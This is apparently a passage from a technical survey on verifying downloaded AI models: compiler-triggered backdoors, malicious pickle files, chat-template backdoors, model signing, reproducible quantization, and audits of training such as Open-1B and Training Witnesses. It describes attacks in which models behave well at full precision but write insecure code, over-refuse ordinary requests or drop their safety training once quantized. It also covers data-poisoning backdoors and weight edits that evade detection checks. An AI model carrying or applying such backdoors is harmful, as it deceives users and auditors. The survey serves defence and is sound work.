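Several researchers have tried to disrupt the backdoor without first locating it. Adding random noise to the input reduced the average success rate of Wang and colleagues' attack from 85% to 47%, but made almost no difference for one model. With higher numerical precision, the average was still 77%, although the backdoor appeared much more often in eager execution, where an auditor might notice it.

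Further training on clean data works better. In Wang and colleagues' tests with torch.compile, it cut the attack's success rate to 2% or less for every model. Möller and colleagues removed most of their backdoors with a single training step. Further training was less effective against Chen and colleagues' attack, which still succeeded 18% to 24% of the time on two models where guessing would give 10%. It also changes the weights, so the user's model no longer matches the published hash. Anyone checking the model must then repeat the extra training as well as the compilation.

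Most formal verification does not address the floating-point differences that compilation can introduce. *TensorRight* (2025) automatically proves that rules for rewriting a model's graph preserve its meaning for arrays of any size. Such proofs can rule out many compiler bugs. But a proof in ordinary algebra would allow the change from (0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1 to 0.1 × x + 0.2, and Chen and colleagues' attack needs only changes like that. Other tools check one compilation at a time. One of these, MLIR-TV, uses a simplified model of floating-point arithmetic so that the proof finishes in reasonable time, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

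A more promising approach is to make the compiled model's output match the original's bit for bit. If M(x) = C(x) for every input, an attacker has no difference to exploit. Testers could also require identical scores again, because any difference would be a real error. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* works towards this by fixing the order in which kernels add numbers. *What Sets the Serving Speed of Looped Language Models?* keeps PyTorch's order of addition and inserts "rounding fences", instructions that force a rounding step the compiler cannot remove. Its fused kernels match PyTorch bit for bit. *Libtt* (2026), a compiler for Tenstorrent's AI chips, achieves the same for several of its fused kernels.

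These findings show that at least some operations can be fused and still give exact results. They don't yet provide a general compiler that guarantees exact results for a whole model, and none of the three compilers that Chen and colleagues first tested gave exact results at its ordinary settings.

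## Downloaded model files: executable contents, signatures and quantization

Even a compiler that preserved every bit would start from a downloaded model file. Some model files contain instructions that run as soon as someone loads them, though people tend to think of the files as data, a list of weights for another program to read. Many others, including most of those that home users run, are third-party conversions of the developer's weights.

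### Files that run code when they load

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch uses it to save models. A pickle file contains instructions that Python carries out one at a time to rebuild an object. Most do simple things, such as making a list or putting a number in it. Others import a function installed on the computer and call it, because rebuilding a complicated object may require it.

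An attacker can use these instructions to import the function that runs operating-system commands and give it any command. The command runs while the model is loading, before the user types a prompt. Kellas, Li and colleagues point out in *PICKLEBALL* (2025) that people have publicized this danger since 2011.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file has a header that gives each tensor's name, shape and number format, followed by the numbers. It contains no instructions, so it can't make the computer call a function. GGUF files also store data rather than Python instructions. A file in either format can still contain a model with a backdoor in its weights.

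In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In October 2026 *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues) reported 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%. The earlier study included repositories of any age and the later one only those created between July 2025 and June 2026, so these figures don't show a fall from 45% to 9%. New models seem to use pickle much less than old ones, but people still download the old ones. Some of the most popular new repositories also contain pickle files, including one from OpenAI with 7.2 million downloads a month.

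Few pickle files appear to be malicious. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) examined how 77,974 model files for PyTorch and Keras, another AI library, behaved when run, and flagged 23 as suspicious, about one in 3,400.

PyTorch reduces the risk with a restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, which lets a pickle file call only functions on a short list. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files had at least one model the loader would reject. Some libraries therefore turn the restriction off, including flair, a text-analysis library whose models need functions that are not on the list.

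Users of those libraries depend on scanners, which read a pickle file's instructions without running them. Hugging Face scans the files it hosts and shows the results on its website. Of the 8,859 recent pickle files with a result, Qin and colleagues found 5,840 labelled "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". In their tests, all the files labelled "unsafe" were false alarms. Scanners can also miss real attacks. Three scanners could not scan a set of unusually packaged files that AI libraries would have loaded.

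Qin and colleagues built a scanner that caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. They also assembled the test files, so the scanner may do less well against attackers who know how it works.

### Code and templates that come with the weights

Safetensors offers less protection if a model also needs its own Python code. A developer who invents a new kind of layer has to supply code that tells the computer how to use the weights. Hugging Face's transformers library downloads and runs this code if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" option. The code can then do anything that the user's other programs can.

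Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), including those of well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1. They ran an automatic code checker on these repositories. Most of its warnings concerned minor programming habits, but 3,803 concerned code that downloads further files from Hugging Face unsafely, so reviewing every file in such a repository does not cover everything the model may load.

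A chat template can do much less, because it normally only assembles the model's input. An altered template could still add a hidden instruction to every conversation, or only to those that mention a certain word. Liu and Tsai cite two 2026 studies that planted backdoors in chat templates without changing the weights. Anyone who tested those weights with the original template would have found nothing wrong.

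The scripts and settings files used with a model can also be harmful. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) wrote a script and a settings file that together changed a model's answers after the model had produced them. Inspecting either file alone was unlikely to reveal this. They demonstrated the attack with fifteen models without changing their weights. The attack also needs a secret key on the machine that runs the model, and anyone who can put one there already has some control over that machine.

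A check that covers only the weights is incomplete, because the template, tokenizer, settings and code are also part of the artifact. A single hash of a GGUF file covers the weights, template and tokenizer, but a safetensors repository usually stores these in separate files.

### Signing the whole model directory

The OpenSSF's model-signing format covers all of these files with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

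1. The publisher's signing program calculates a hash for each file in the model's directory.
2. It puts the hashes in a single list, called a manifest, and signs the list.
3. It saves the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model's own files don't change.
4. After downloading the model, the user runs a program that recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature.

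The publisher can sign a model with its own key, with a company certificate or through Sigstore. Users also need to know whose signature to expect. IBM, for example, includes a signature file with its Granite models and tells users which IBM email address should be listed as the signer.

The table shows what a publisher would leave unprotected by signing only the weights.

| File | What an attacker could do by changing it | Would a signature on the weights alone reveal it? |
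|---|---|---|
| Weights | Change what the model has learned | Yes |
| Chat template | Add hidden instructions to the prompt | No |
| Tokenizer | Give the model different tokens from the ones the user's text should produce | No |
| Settings | Change how the program runs the model | No |
| Custom Python code | Run any program on the user's computer | No |

A signed manifest reveals all five changes if it lists all five files, but it may not reveal that a file is out of date. Kliukovkin (2026) points out in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that an attacker who controls the storage could supply an older model that the same publisher once signed, or a different model. The program should therefore also check the model's name and version, or compare its hash with one the user already has. It should refuse a model whose signature is missing, because an attacker can delete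 the signature file.

### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Users following NVIDIA's instructions download the model, its signature and the certificate for checking the signature from NVIDIA's service. An attacker who took over that service could replace all three. Users who checked the new signature against a certificate they had saved earlier would notice, because the two would not match.

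According to OpenSSF, Google has also tested automatic signing on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and data. The site signs each model as the author uploads it, so authors don't have to do anything new. But if an attacker uploaded a model from a stolen account, the site would presumably sign that too. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing earlier, in the workflow that trains the model, so that the signature identifies that workflow.

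Signatures help only if someone checks them, and Kliukovkin reports that systems that run models for customers still leave this as a manual step. The check can add little time if the computer calculates the file's hash during the download. For a 140-gigabyte model, this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while calculating the hash afterwards added 53% because the computer had to read the whole file again.

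A check at download doesn't detect later changes to the file on the user's disk. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) therefore checks the model each time it loads. It calculates the model's hashes on the graphics card, which was up to 269 times faster than the paper's comparison program on an ordinary processor.

A signature no longer applies once somebody converts the model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) notes that every round of further training or quantization produces a model that needs new hashes and a new signature. Most people who run models at home use a quantized file, which the developer's signature does not cover.

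### What determines the bytes of a quantized file

Quantization is a build step, with the original weights as its main source. Liu and Tsai divide everything that can affect the result into five inputs:

| Input | What it contains | What a rebuilder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The full-precision model, usually in 16-bit form | The same file |
| Recipe | The number format for each tensor | The full list of formats if the publisher departed from the standard one |
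| Calibration data | Statistics showing which weights matter most | The publisher's finished statistics |
| Other components | The tokenizer, chat template and descriptive entries | The same copies |
| Build environment | The version of llama.cpp, the compiler, the processor type and the arithmetic settings | The same environment, or one that gives the same result |

The calibration statistics come from running the model on sample text. Llama.cpp's users call the resulting file an "imatrix", short for importance matrix.

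The build environment matters because the quantizer tries several slightly different scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest total error. If two scales are almost equally good for the whole block, a rounding difference in the last digit can change which one the quantizer keeps, and many of the stored numbers may then change. In the earlier example, a scale of 0.02 turned a weight of 0.137 into 7, but a scale of 0.0212 would turn it into 6.

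### Not recorded and not reproducible

In August 2026 Liu and Tsai checked the 198 popular GGUF repositories introduced earlier for everything needed to rebuild their files. They define the Independent Verifiability Rate as the number of files that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit, divided by the number examined. When they counted a file as rebuildable only if it had a full record of its inputs, the rate was 0 out of 198.

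That result mainly reflects missing records. The GGUF format has no standard place to record the build environment, so no publisher could have passed by filling in the file's metadata. Nineteen model cards, the descriptions that publishers write for people to read, named the release of llama.cpp, but none gave enough detail to recreate the build environment.

A file with incomplete records may still be reproducible if a rebuilder can guess the missing settings. If the rebuilt weights have the same hash as the published ones, the match is as convincing as one made from a written record, because different weights would almost never produce the same hash by accident. A mismatch is much less informative, because the rebuilder may have guessed wrongly. Publishers should therefore record their settings even if a determined rebuilder could find them.

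### Rebuilding eight published files

Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild files from four of the repositories, all from a publisher called bartowski, who discloses more than most. The repositories included the 16-bit models and the imatrix files, and their cards named the llama.cpp release. The researchers chose a 4-bit file and an 8-bit file from each.

They compared the tensors rather than the whole files because the quantizer writes the imatrix's file path on the publisher's computer into the metadata. The table gives the results on x86, the processor type in most PCs.

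| Published file | Tensors that matched using the model card | After adding the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 260 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 341 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 299 of 335 | 335 of 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 393 of 441 | 441 of 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 339 of 339 | Not needed |
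| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 170 of 339 | No change |

Only one of the eight files matched using the information on the cards. Seven matched once the researchers supplied two settings that the cards omitted.

The first setting was the recipe, meaning the format used for each tensor. The model cards labeled the 4-bit files "Q4_K_M", a standard llama.cpp preset, but the publisher had kept some tensors in more precise formats. The researchers read the actual formats from the published file's header and used them to rebuild all 23 published versions of the smallest model. None had matched when they used the card alone.

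The other setting controls whether the compiler may fuse multiplications with additions, which changes the rounding. In the releases that matched, the quantizer doesn't fuse them by default on ordinary PCs, but the researchers had to turn fusion off on an Apple computer with an Arm processor. Five of the eight files then matched. Two of the other three differed only in all-zero blocks, for which the two processor types stored different codes with the same meaning.

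The rebuilt 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B did not match the published file on either machine. The older llama.cpp release used to make it adapted the quantizer to the processor that compiled it, and the researchers did not find the publisher's exact environment. The mismatch doesn't show that the file is suspicious, but it does show that an unrecorded setting can prevent even a careful rebuilder from verifying a file.

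Liu and Tsai also could not exactly reproduce the smallest model's imatrix. Running the same weights on the same sample text gave statistics that typically differed from the publisher's by about 0.005%, and using them changed 141 of the 335 tensors. Rebuilders therefore need the publisher's own imatrix and have to accept it without being able to reproduce it. A dishonest publisher might choose misleading statistics, and a rebuild using them would still match.

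The comparison also left out the chat template, which is in the metadata, so a file with a malicious template could have passed the tensor check. The rebuilder would have to compare the template with the developer's copy separately.

Rebuilding the quantized file also doesn't show that the publisher's 16-bit file came from the developer's weights. The researchers checked that earlier conversion for one other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and reproduced the published 16-bit file exactly.

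### One compiler setting for the same result

Turning off fused arithmetic prevents most of this problem in future files. Liu and Tsai quantized one model into four formats on an Apple computer and a Linux PC. With the default settings, only one format produced identical files on both machines. After they compiled the quantizer with the option "-ffp-contract=off", all four formats produced identical files.

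The change had almost no effect on quality. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers tested only one model and one format.

A developer had already proposed making this the default in llama.cpp, but the proposal was still open in September 2026. Adopting it seems clearly worthwhile. Publishers would still need to record the llama.cpp version and processor type, because the blocks of zeros show that some environments would still differ.

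### Why an almost identical file is not enough

Accepting a rebuilt model that is nearly the same as the published one may be simpler than requiring an exact match. An honest rebuild with fused arithmetic changed only 0.22% of the weights in one 4-bit model, mostly by tiny amounts. Random tampering usually makes larger changes, so a statistical test can often tell the two apart.

The test can still miss an attacker's changes. Liu and Tsai estimate that about two million randomly placed changes could pass as ordinary differences between environments in a model with 1.5 billion weights. An attacker who chooses the changes carefully needs far fewer. By adjusting the weights for a single token, they made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their three statistical tests detected the changes. The attack worked for two of the three prompts they tried.

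Another possible shortcut is to rebuild only a random sample of the blocks. If an attacker has changed m of a model's N blocks, and a rebuilder checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one change is approximately

1 − e<sup>−km/N</sup>.

A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 blocks have changed, the rebuilder must check about 810,000, or 3% of the model, to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. But the developer's signature normally covers a hash of the whole original file, so the rebuilder has to download all 14 gigabytes to confirm that the sampled weights are genuine. At that point it makes more sense to rebuild the entire quantized file.

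### Connecting the quantized file to the original weights

As with the dishonest converter described earlier, a signature on the quantized file shows who published it but not which weights it came from. Liu and Tsai therefore propose that converters sign a manifest with more information than the OpenSSF format requires. It would identify the original weights, the recipe, the imatrix, the other components and the build environment. The manifest would still be only the converter's claim, but others could test it:

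1. A rebuilder downloads the inputs and checks them against the manifest.
2. The rebuilder repeats the conversion and compares the result with the published file.
3. The rebuilder signs the result of the comparison and puts it in a public log, where the converter can't quietly remove it.
4. Users look up the result before running the file.

Users could avoid downloading the original weights and running the quantizer themselves, but they would have to trust at least one rebuilder to do this honestly, as with ordinary programs.

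Most of the technology for verifying quantized models already exists. A tool called ggufpacker records the inputs when it creates a quantized model and can check that other machines get the same result. SLSA's provenance format has places for the calibration data and build settings, but doesn't require converters to fill them in. A draft standard for recording a model's history includes hashes of the original weights, the quantized file and the quantizer. A hash can confirm that someone has the same quantizer, but building an equivalent one for another type of processor requires more information.

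Llama.cpp quantizes on the computer's main processor, so a rebuilder doesn't need an expensive graphics card. Liu and Tsai quantized on one Apple computer and one workstation. Their results don't extend to GPTQ and AWQ, two other popular methods, which normally run on graphics cards. If those methods can't be made to produce the same bytes on every machine, converters may need attestable builds instead.

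### Models that become harmful when honestly quantized

These checks would catch a dishonest converter, but not a dishonest publisher of the original weights. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) made models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved after an ordinary conversion to GGUF, without the converter's involvement in the attack. Chen and colleagues similarly designed models to change when compiled, rather than when quantized.

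The table gives results for Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. Each row is a separate attack, and the researchers prepared a different model for each one.

| What they measured | Original model, full precision | Altered model, full precision | Altered model, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code in which a checker found no security flaw | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Ordinary requests that the model refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
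| Answers that mentioned McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

In the first attack, someone comparing the full-precision models would probably have preferred the altered one, since it appeared to write safer code. It also scored almost the same as the original on a general-knowledge test, but its 4-bit version wrote insecure code most of the time.

An attacker doesn't have to know which GGUF format people will choose. Egashira and colleagues made one model that wrote secure code at full precision but much less secure code in all nine formats they tested. Depending on the format, 11.3% to 44.4% of the code had no detected flaw.

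They also tested whether quantization could remove a model's safety training. At full precision, attempts to make an altered version of Qwen2.5-3B answer harmful requests succeeded 8.0% of the time. After conversion to 4 bits, they succeeded 93.7% of the time. The increase was smaller for a Llama model of about the same size, from 0% to 75.0%.

With two other quantization methods, the attack still produced insecure code but rarely inserted the chosen brand name. Liu and Tsai tried the published attack program on a model with half a billion weights and did not get a working backdoor. But the results for larger models are strong enough that nobody should assume a quantized model is safe because the full-precision version passed its tests. Safety testers need to run the quantized file itself, preferably in each format the publisher offers.

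Adding a small amount of random noise to the weights before quantization disrupted the attack on code security. The right amount depended on the model, and too much made the model less capable. Anyone who used this defence when converting a model would also have to publish the exact noise, or people rebuilding the file would get a different one.

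## Whether released weights came from the declared training

A rebuilder can trace a quantized model back to the developer's full-precision weights, but no further. The developer made those weights by training, in which a program shows the model batches of text and, after each one, slightly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts such text better. Each adjustment is called a step. A developer could claim that a model learned only from a public collection of web pages but secretly add documents that plant a backdoor, and nobody would notice by looking at the weights. To rule this out, somebody has to check that the declared data and code produced the released file.

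### Are weights source code or a compiled file?

Training a model is like compiling a program. It turns source that people can read, in this case the training data, code and settings, into a large file of weights that they can't.

The GNU General Public License, however, defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. People who want to change a language model rarely retrain it from scratch. They usually fine-tune it, which means training the released weights a little more on new examples, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. The weights themselves therefore look like source code under the licence's definition.

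The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't have to release the data itself because, the Initiative says, the law often prevents them from sharing it, for example if it includes medical records. Critics such as Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy replied that the public can't reproduce how a system was built without its training data, and that calling a system open source when its data is withheld weakens the term.

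Debian has to decide which models may enter its main archive, where everything is supposed to come with source. In an unofficial policy, the Debian developer Mo Zhou calls a model "ToxicCandy" if it has a free licence but no free training data. In 2025 Zhou proposed a vote on keeping such models out of the main archive, then withdrew the proposal because the developers had not discussed the issue enough.

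| Question | Source code | Compiled program | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people read it to learn what it does? | Yes | With great effort | Hardly at all |
| Can people change it directly? | Yes | With difficulty | Yes, usually by further training |
| Did a program make it from other material? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

People can edit weights much more easily than a compiled program, but some changes still require the original training data. For example, the only reliable way to remove everything a model learned from one document is to train it again without that document, because the document's influence is spread over billions of weights.

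The weights are an artifact for the purpose of checking correspondence, because the developer produced them from something else, though their status is less clear for licensing. The Initiative's standard of a substantially equivalent system is too loose for checking correspondence, since two models could be equally capable while only one contains a backdoor.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

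Some developers publish everything needed to repeat the training. The largest such effort so far is the Marin project's model, which has 535 billion weights and uses 23 billion of them at a time. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), it is training on 18 trillion tokens while the public follows its progress live. The project also publishes its code, experiments and logs, and predicted how well the model would score when pretraining, the main stage of training, ended on December 1.

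This record would make a crude deception difficult, but an outsider who repeated the training on other hardware would almost certainly get different weights. Rounding may slightly change the result of the first step, and each later step starts from the result of the one before, so the differences carry through the rest of the training. Two runs of the declared training can therefore end with different weights even if the models are equally good.

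A mismatch in the final weights therefore doesn't show whether the developer was honest, because honest and dishonest developers would both produce one. Researchers have dealt with this either by accepting small differences or by eliminating them.

### Accepting small differences

Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, was meant to show that somebody had done the work of training a model, for example in a dispute over who owned it. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, as checkpoints, and records which data and settings each step used. A verifier then starts from some of the checkpoints, repeats the training up to the next one, and accepts the proof if the resulting weights are close enough to the trainer's. To save work, the verifier concentrates on the intervals in which the weights changed most.

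Attackers can exploit a check that only requires retrained weights to be "close enough" to the released ones. Rui Zhang and colleagues soon showed how to start with a finished model and work backwards, altering training examples until they appeared to produce the required weights. In 2023, a group that included some of the verification method's inventors published forgeries that took less computation and worked under a wider range of settings for the check.

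Proof-of-training-data, which Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud introduced in 2023, is a method for checking which data a model learned from. The trainer commits to the data and its order and gives the verifier checkpoints. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so if each checkpoint shows this effect for the documents the trainer claims to have just used, the model probably did train on them.

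The method is much worse at showing that the model was trained on nothing else. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) note that a model can show the expected effect for every declared document even if the trainer secretly added others. In their tests, the method could not reliably detect such additions. This is a serious weakness because a backdoor needs very little data. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used only about 250 documents to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights.

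A cryptographic proof can avoid both problems by showing that every training step was correct, without revealing the data. But one such system, cited by Liu and Sharma, takes up to a second per step for a model with 10 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of a small language model today.

### Eliminating the differences

If repeating a training step always gives exactly the same bits, the verifier doesn't need to allow for small differences, which an attacker could otherwise use to hide changes. In 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reported that training could be repeated exactly on three types of NVIDIA graphics card. The trainer calculates at higher precision than necessary and then rounds, which removes most of the differences between cards. If a number is so close to the midpoint between two rounded values that two cards might round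 it differently, the trainer records which way it rounded so that the verifier can do the same. The method worked for an image model with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million.

*Verde* (2025) introduced RepOps, a software library that makes every processor do the arithmetic in the same order. Its purpose was to settle disputes between companies that do machine-learning work for a client. If two companies return different results, a referee can find where their calculations first disagree and repeat only that part. Without RepOps, two honest companies could also get different results, so a disagreement would not show that either was at fault.

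Gensyn, the company behind RepOps, has since used it to train a language model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues released the model in September 2026 (*Open-1B*). It has 1.61 billion weights and learned from 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. The training ran on 48 NVIDIA H100 data-centre GPUs in six servers, but an auditor can repeat any step on one ordinary computer. Supported hardware includes Intel, AMD and Arm processors, NVIDIA cards and Apple computers.

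### How Open-1B fixes the order of everything

To get the same bits on such different machines, Donaghy and colleagues had to control much more than the order of addition.

| What differs between machines | What Open-1B does |
|---|---|
| Processors split a long sum in different ways | Adds the numbers in one fixed order |
| Some compilers fuse multiplications with additions | Never fuses them |
| Apple's graphics chips replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while other processors normally keep them | Replaces them with zero everywhere |
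| Each platform has its own random-number generator | Calculates each random number from the starting seed and its position in the sequence |
| An ordinary processor divides exactly before rounding, while an NVIDIA card multiplies by a rounded reciprocal | Multiplies by the same precomputed reciprocal everywhere |

The auditor also has to give the model the same text in the same order. In many training programs, changing the number of GPUs changes which documents end up together in a batch. Open-1B's training program first arranges the data into a single numbered sequence of text windows and only then divides the work. With 48 GPUs, the first GPU takes windows 0, 48, 96 and so on. With 24, it would take 0, 24, 48 and so on, but each step would still cover the same windows overall. The order depends only on the list of data files and the seed, which was 42.

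In 2021 researchers showed that an attacker can make a model misbehave by choosing the order of its training examples, without changing any of them. Requiring the trainer to derive the order from a published seed also makes this attack harder, because the trainer can't choose the order freely. A dishonest trainer could still try many seeds and publish the one that best serves the attack.

Finally, the GPUs have to combine their results. After each batch, every GPU has its own suggestion for how to adjust the weights, and the cluster averages them. NVIDIA's standard software for this chooses the order of addition according to how the machines are connected. When Donaghy and colleagues added the same numbers on one device, the result agreed to about one part in a hundred billion, which is still not an exact match. They therefore replaced this software. Within each server, the GPUs' results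 go into the sum in numerical order. The six servers' totals then combine in pairs:

((1 + 2) + (3 + 4)) + (5 + 6)

An auditor with one computer does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and adds the results in this same pattern.

### Auditing a step

Gensyn released the weights, the full dataset, the training code and a program for carrying out audits. It also released a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every single step. The hash covers the step's data, the weights, the adjustments and the optimizer state, which consists of running averages that the training program uses to decide how far to move each weight. An audit goes roughly like this:

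1. The auditor downloads a checkpoint. With the optimizer state, this comes to about 16 gigabytes.
2. The program works out which text the step used and in what order.
3. It repeats the work of each GPU, combines the results and adjusts the weights.
4. It calculates a hash of the outcome and compares it with the published one.

If the hashes match, the declared data and code turned the earlier weights into the later ones. If they don't, rounding can't explain the mismatch, so the auditor has found either a real discrepancy or a fault in the software or hardware.

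The checkpoints are 100 steps apart, so an auditor checking a step halfway between two of them would presumably have to repeat about 50 steps to reach it. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on a single server, one H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step, roughly 25 hours for 100 steps and about 2.4 years for the whole run. Most home graphics cards would take much longer. The researchers therefore want many volunteers to check different steps, the way people review different parts of an open-source program.

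According to the paper, the whole run ends in a single hash that "definitively proves" the training was exactly as declared. The hash proves this only if somebody has checked all the steps. Until then, the hashes are the trainer's claims, and a dishonest trainer could publish a hash for an altered step as easily as for an honest one.

The paper does not include a count of the steps outsiders have audited, and nobody appears to have published one. The run stopped and restarted several times from earlier checkpoints, so the cluster repeated some steps, and Gensyn's engineers confirmed that the hashes agreed. This is good evidence that the method works on Gensyn's own machines, but it is not an independent audit.

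### The part that auditors may be unable to read

Auditors can read Open-1B's data and training code, but possibly not the source of RepOps, the code that does the arithmetic. The paper calls RepOps "proprietary" and doesn't say whether auditors receive its source. Gensyn also uses RepOps in REE, its product for running finished models. According to Gensyn's documentation, REE's scripts are open source, but REE also downloads proprietary components from the company's servers under the company's licence. Open-1B's audit program may have different terms.

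As with a closed compiler, malicious code hidden in RepOps would affect both the training and every audit, so the hashes would still match. There is no sign of such code, but a successful audit could not rule it out.

If Gensyn published the exact order of every operation in RepOps, other programmers could write an independent version, which should give the same bits. A hidden addition to RepOps would then cause a mismatch, much as a compiler backdoor does in diverse double-compiling. Code for reproducible arithmetic can be public. Microsoft, for example, has published a library for reproducible deep learning on GitHub.

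Auditors also need the right version of the library. According to Gensyn's documentation, an update to REE changed the exact output of one operation, so the current release no longer reproduces some older results. Anyone auditing Open-1B in ten years will need a saved copy of the version used to train it.

### What reproducible training costs

On one server, Open-1B's training code was 6.8 times slower than a standard PyTorch version of the same model. On six servers it was 5.2 times slower, mainly because PyTorch lost more of its speed to communication between servers. These figures leave out hashing, which added about six seconds to every step. With hashing included, training on six servers took about 6.7 times as long as with PyTorch.

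The comparison also somewhat understates RepOps's slowdown, because Open-1B does most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers and the PyTorch version uses 16-bit ones. When both used 16 bits, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on one server. Donaghy and colleagues chose 8 bits to reduce this slowdown, but that made the training less stable and the model slightly worse at predicting text.

Because the training was slower, Gensyn did less of it. Open-1B scored 50.1 on a set of ten standard tests, while OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size that learned from ten times as much text, scored 61.5. The slowdown would be harder to accept for larger models. Marin's run requires roughly 600 times as much arithmetic as Open-1B's, and a fivefold slowdown would turn its planned three months of pretraining into well over a year. The slowdown may shrink, since the researchers expect to remove nearly all of the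 hashing time by hashing on the GPUs.

### Checking the training while it runs

Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, is far cheaper because it doesn't need identical results on different hardware. It repeats a small random sample of steps on the trainer's own machines while the training is going on. A protected program runs alongside the training and does the following at each step:

1. It records a fingerprint of the weights and hashes of the optimizer state and the data.
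2. The trainer carries out the step, and the program records the fingerprint and hash of the result.
3. The program calculates a random number from these records and secret information. In the researchers' tests, this selected 1% of steps for checking.
4. If it selects the step, the program repeats it and compares the outcome with the record.
5. It signs the record, links it to the previous one with a hash, and replaces the signing key.

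The program chooses which steps to check only after it has recorded the result, so the trainer can't cheat only on steps that won't be checked. The trainer also can't keep restarting until the selection is favourable, because the verifier registers each attempt and treats an abandoned one as a failure.

At the end, the trainer has a certificate that anyone can check without a GPU. The verifier confirms that the records form an unbroken chain and that the released weights have the right fingerprint. The trainer can keep the data and training method secret, whereas Open-1B's auditors need both to repeat the steps themselves. The records also contain hashes of short stretches of the training text, so a verifier can check whether a known passage, such as a benchmark question, was among them. A reworded question would have different hashes, so the verifier would miss it.

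With these checks, training a model of 2.02 billion weights on two H100s took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. This kind of setting suits the system best because it can do much of its copying while the GPUs wait for each other. The researchers measured the time over 100 million tokens, a tiny part of a normal training run.

### How the fingerprint can miss a change

Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program fingerprints each row of a weight matrix by calculating a limited number of weighted sums. If a row has four weights and the fingerprint is a single sum that multiplies each weight by 0.5, raising one weight by 0.1 changes the fingerprint by 0.05. But if an attacker raises one weight by 0.1 and lowers another by 0.1, the fingerprint stays the same. With more sums, the attacker has to change more weights to keep every sum the same. Liu and Sharma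 prove that with 20 sums, for example, at least 21 weights in the row must change.

This matters less if the trainer secretly adds data, because extra data also changes the optimizer state, which the program compares in full whenever it repeats a step. But an attacker who edits the weights directly can leave the optimizer state unchanged. The program then relies on an exact comparison of one randomly chosen weight. If only 21 of 2.02 billion weights have changed, it has about one chance in 100 million of choosing one of them, and it repeats only one step in 100. The proof therefore gives almost no protection against a small, carefully chosen edit.

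The experiments are more encouraging. Liu and Sharma tried to change what a model with 100 million weights did on certain texts without affecting its fingerprint or its ordinary behaviour. All the altered models they report still had a detectably different fingerprint, but they used only one search method on one small model. Liu and Tsai changed a quantized model's answer by adjusting only the weights for a single token, and it would be worth testing whether an edit like theirs could pass the fingerprint check.

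### Relying on a program the trainer controls

Training Witnesses depends even more on the protected program, which runs on the trainer's computer and contains the signing keys. The researchers obfuscated it, scrambling its code to make it hard to understand or modify. They explicitly assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour, extract its code or alter it without invalidating the certificate. A trainer who extracted the keys could sign a valid certificate for a training run that never took place.

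This assumption is doubtful against a determined attacker. The paper cites a well-known 2003 design for hiding a cryptographic key inside a program, but other cryptographers extracted the key from that design in 2004. Part of the protected program also runs in the same Python environment as the trainer's code, and the researchers call their protection of that environment "best-effort".

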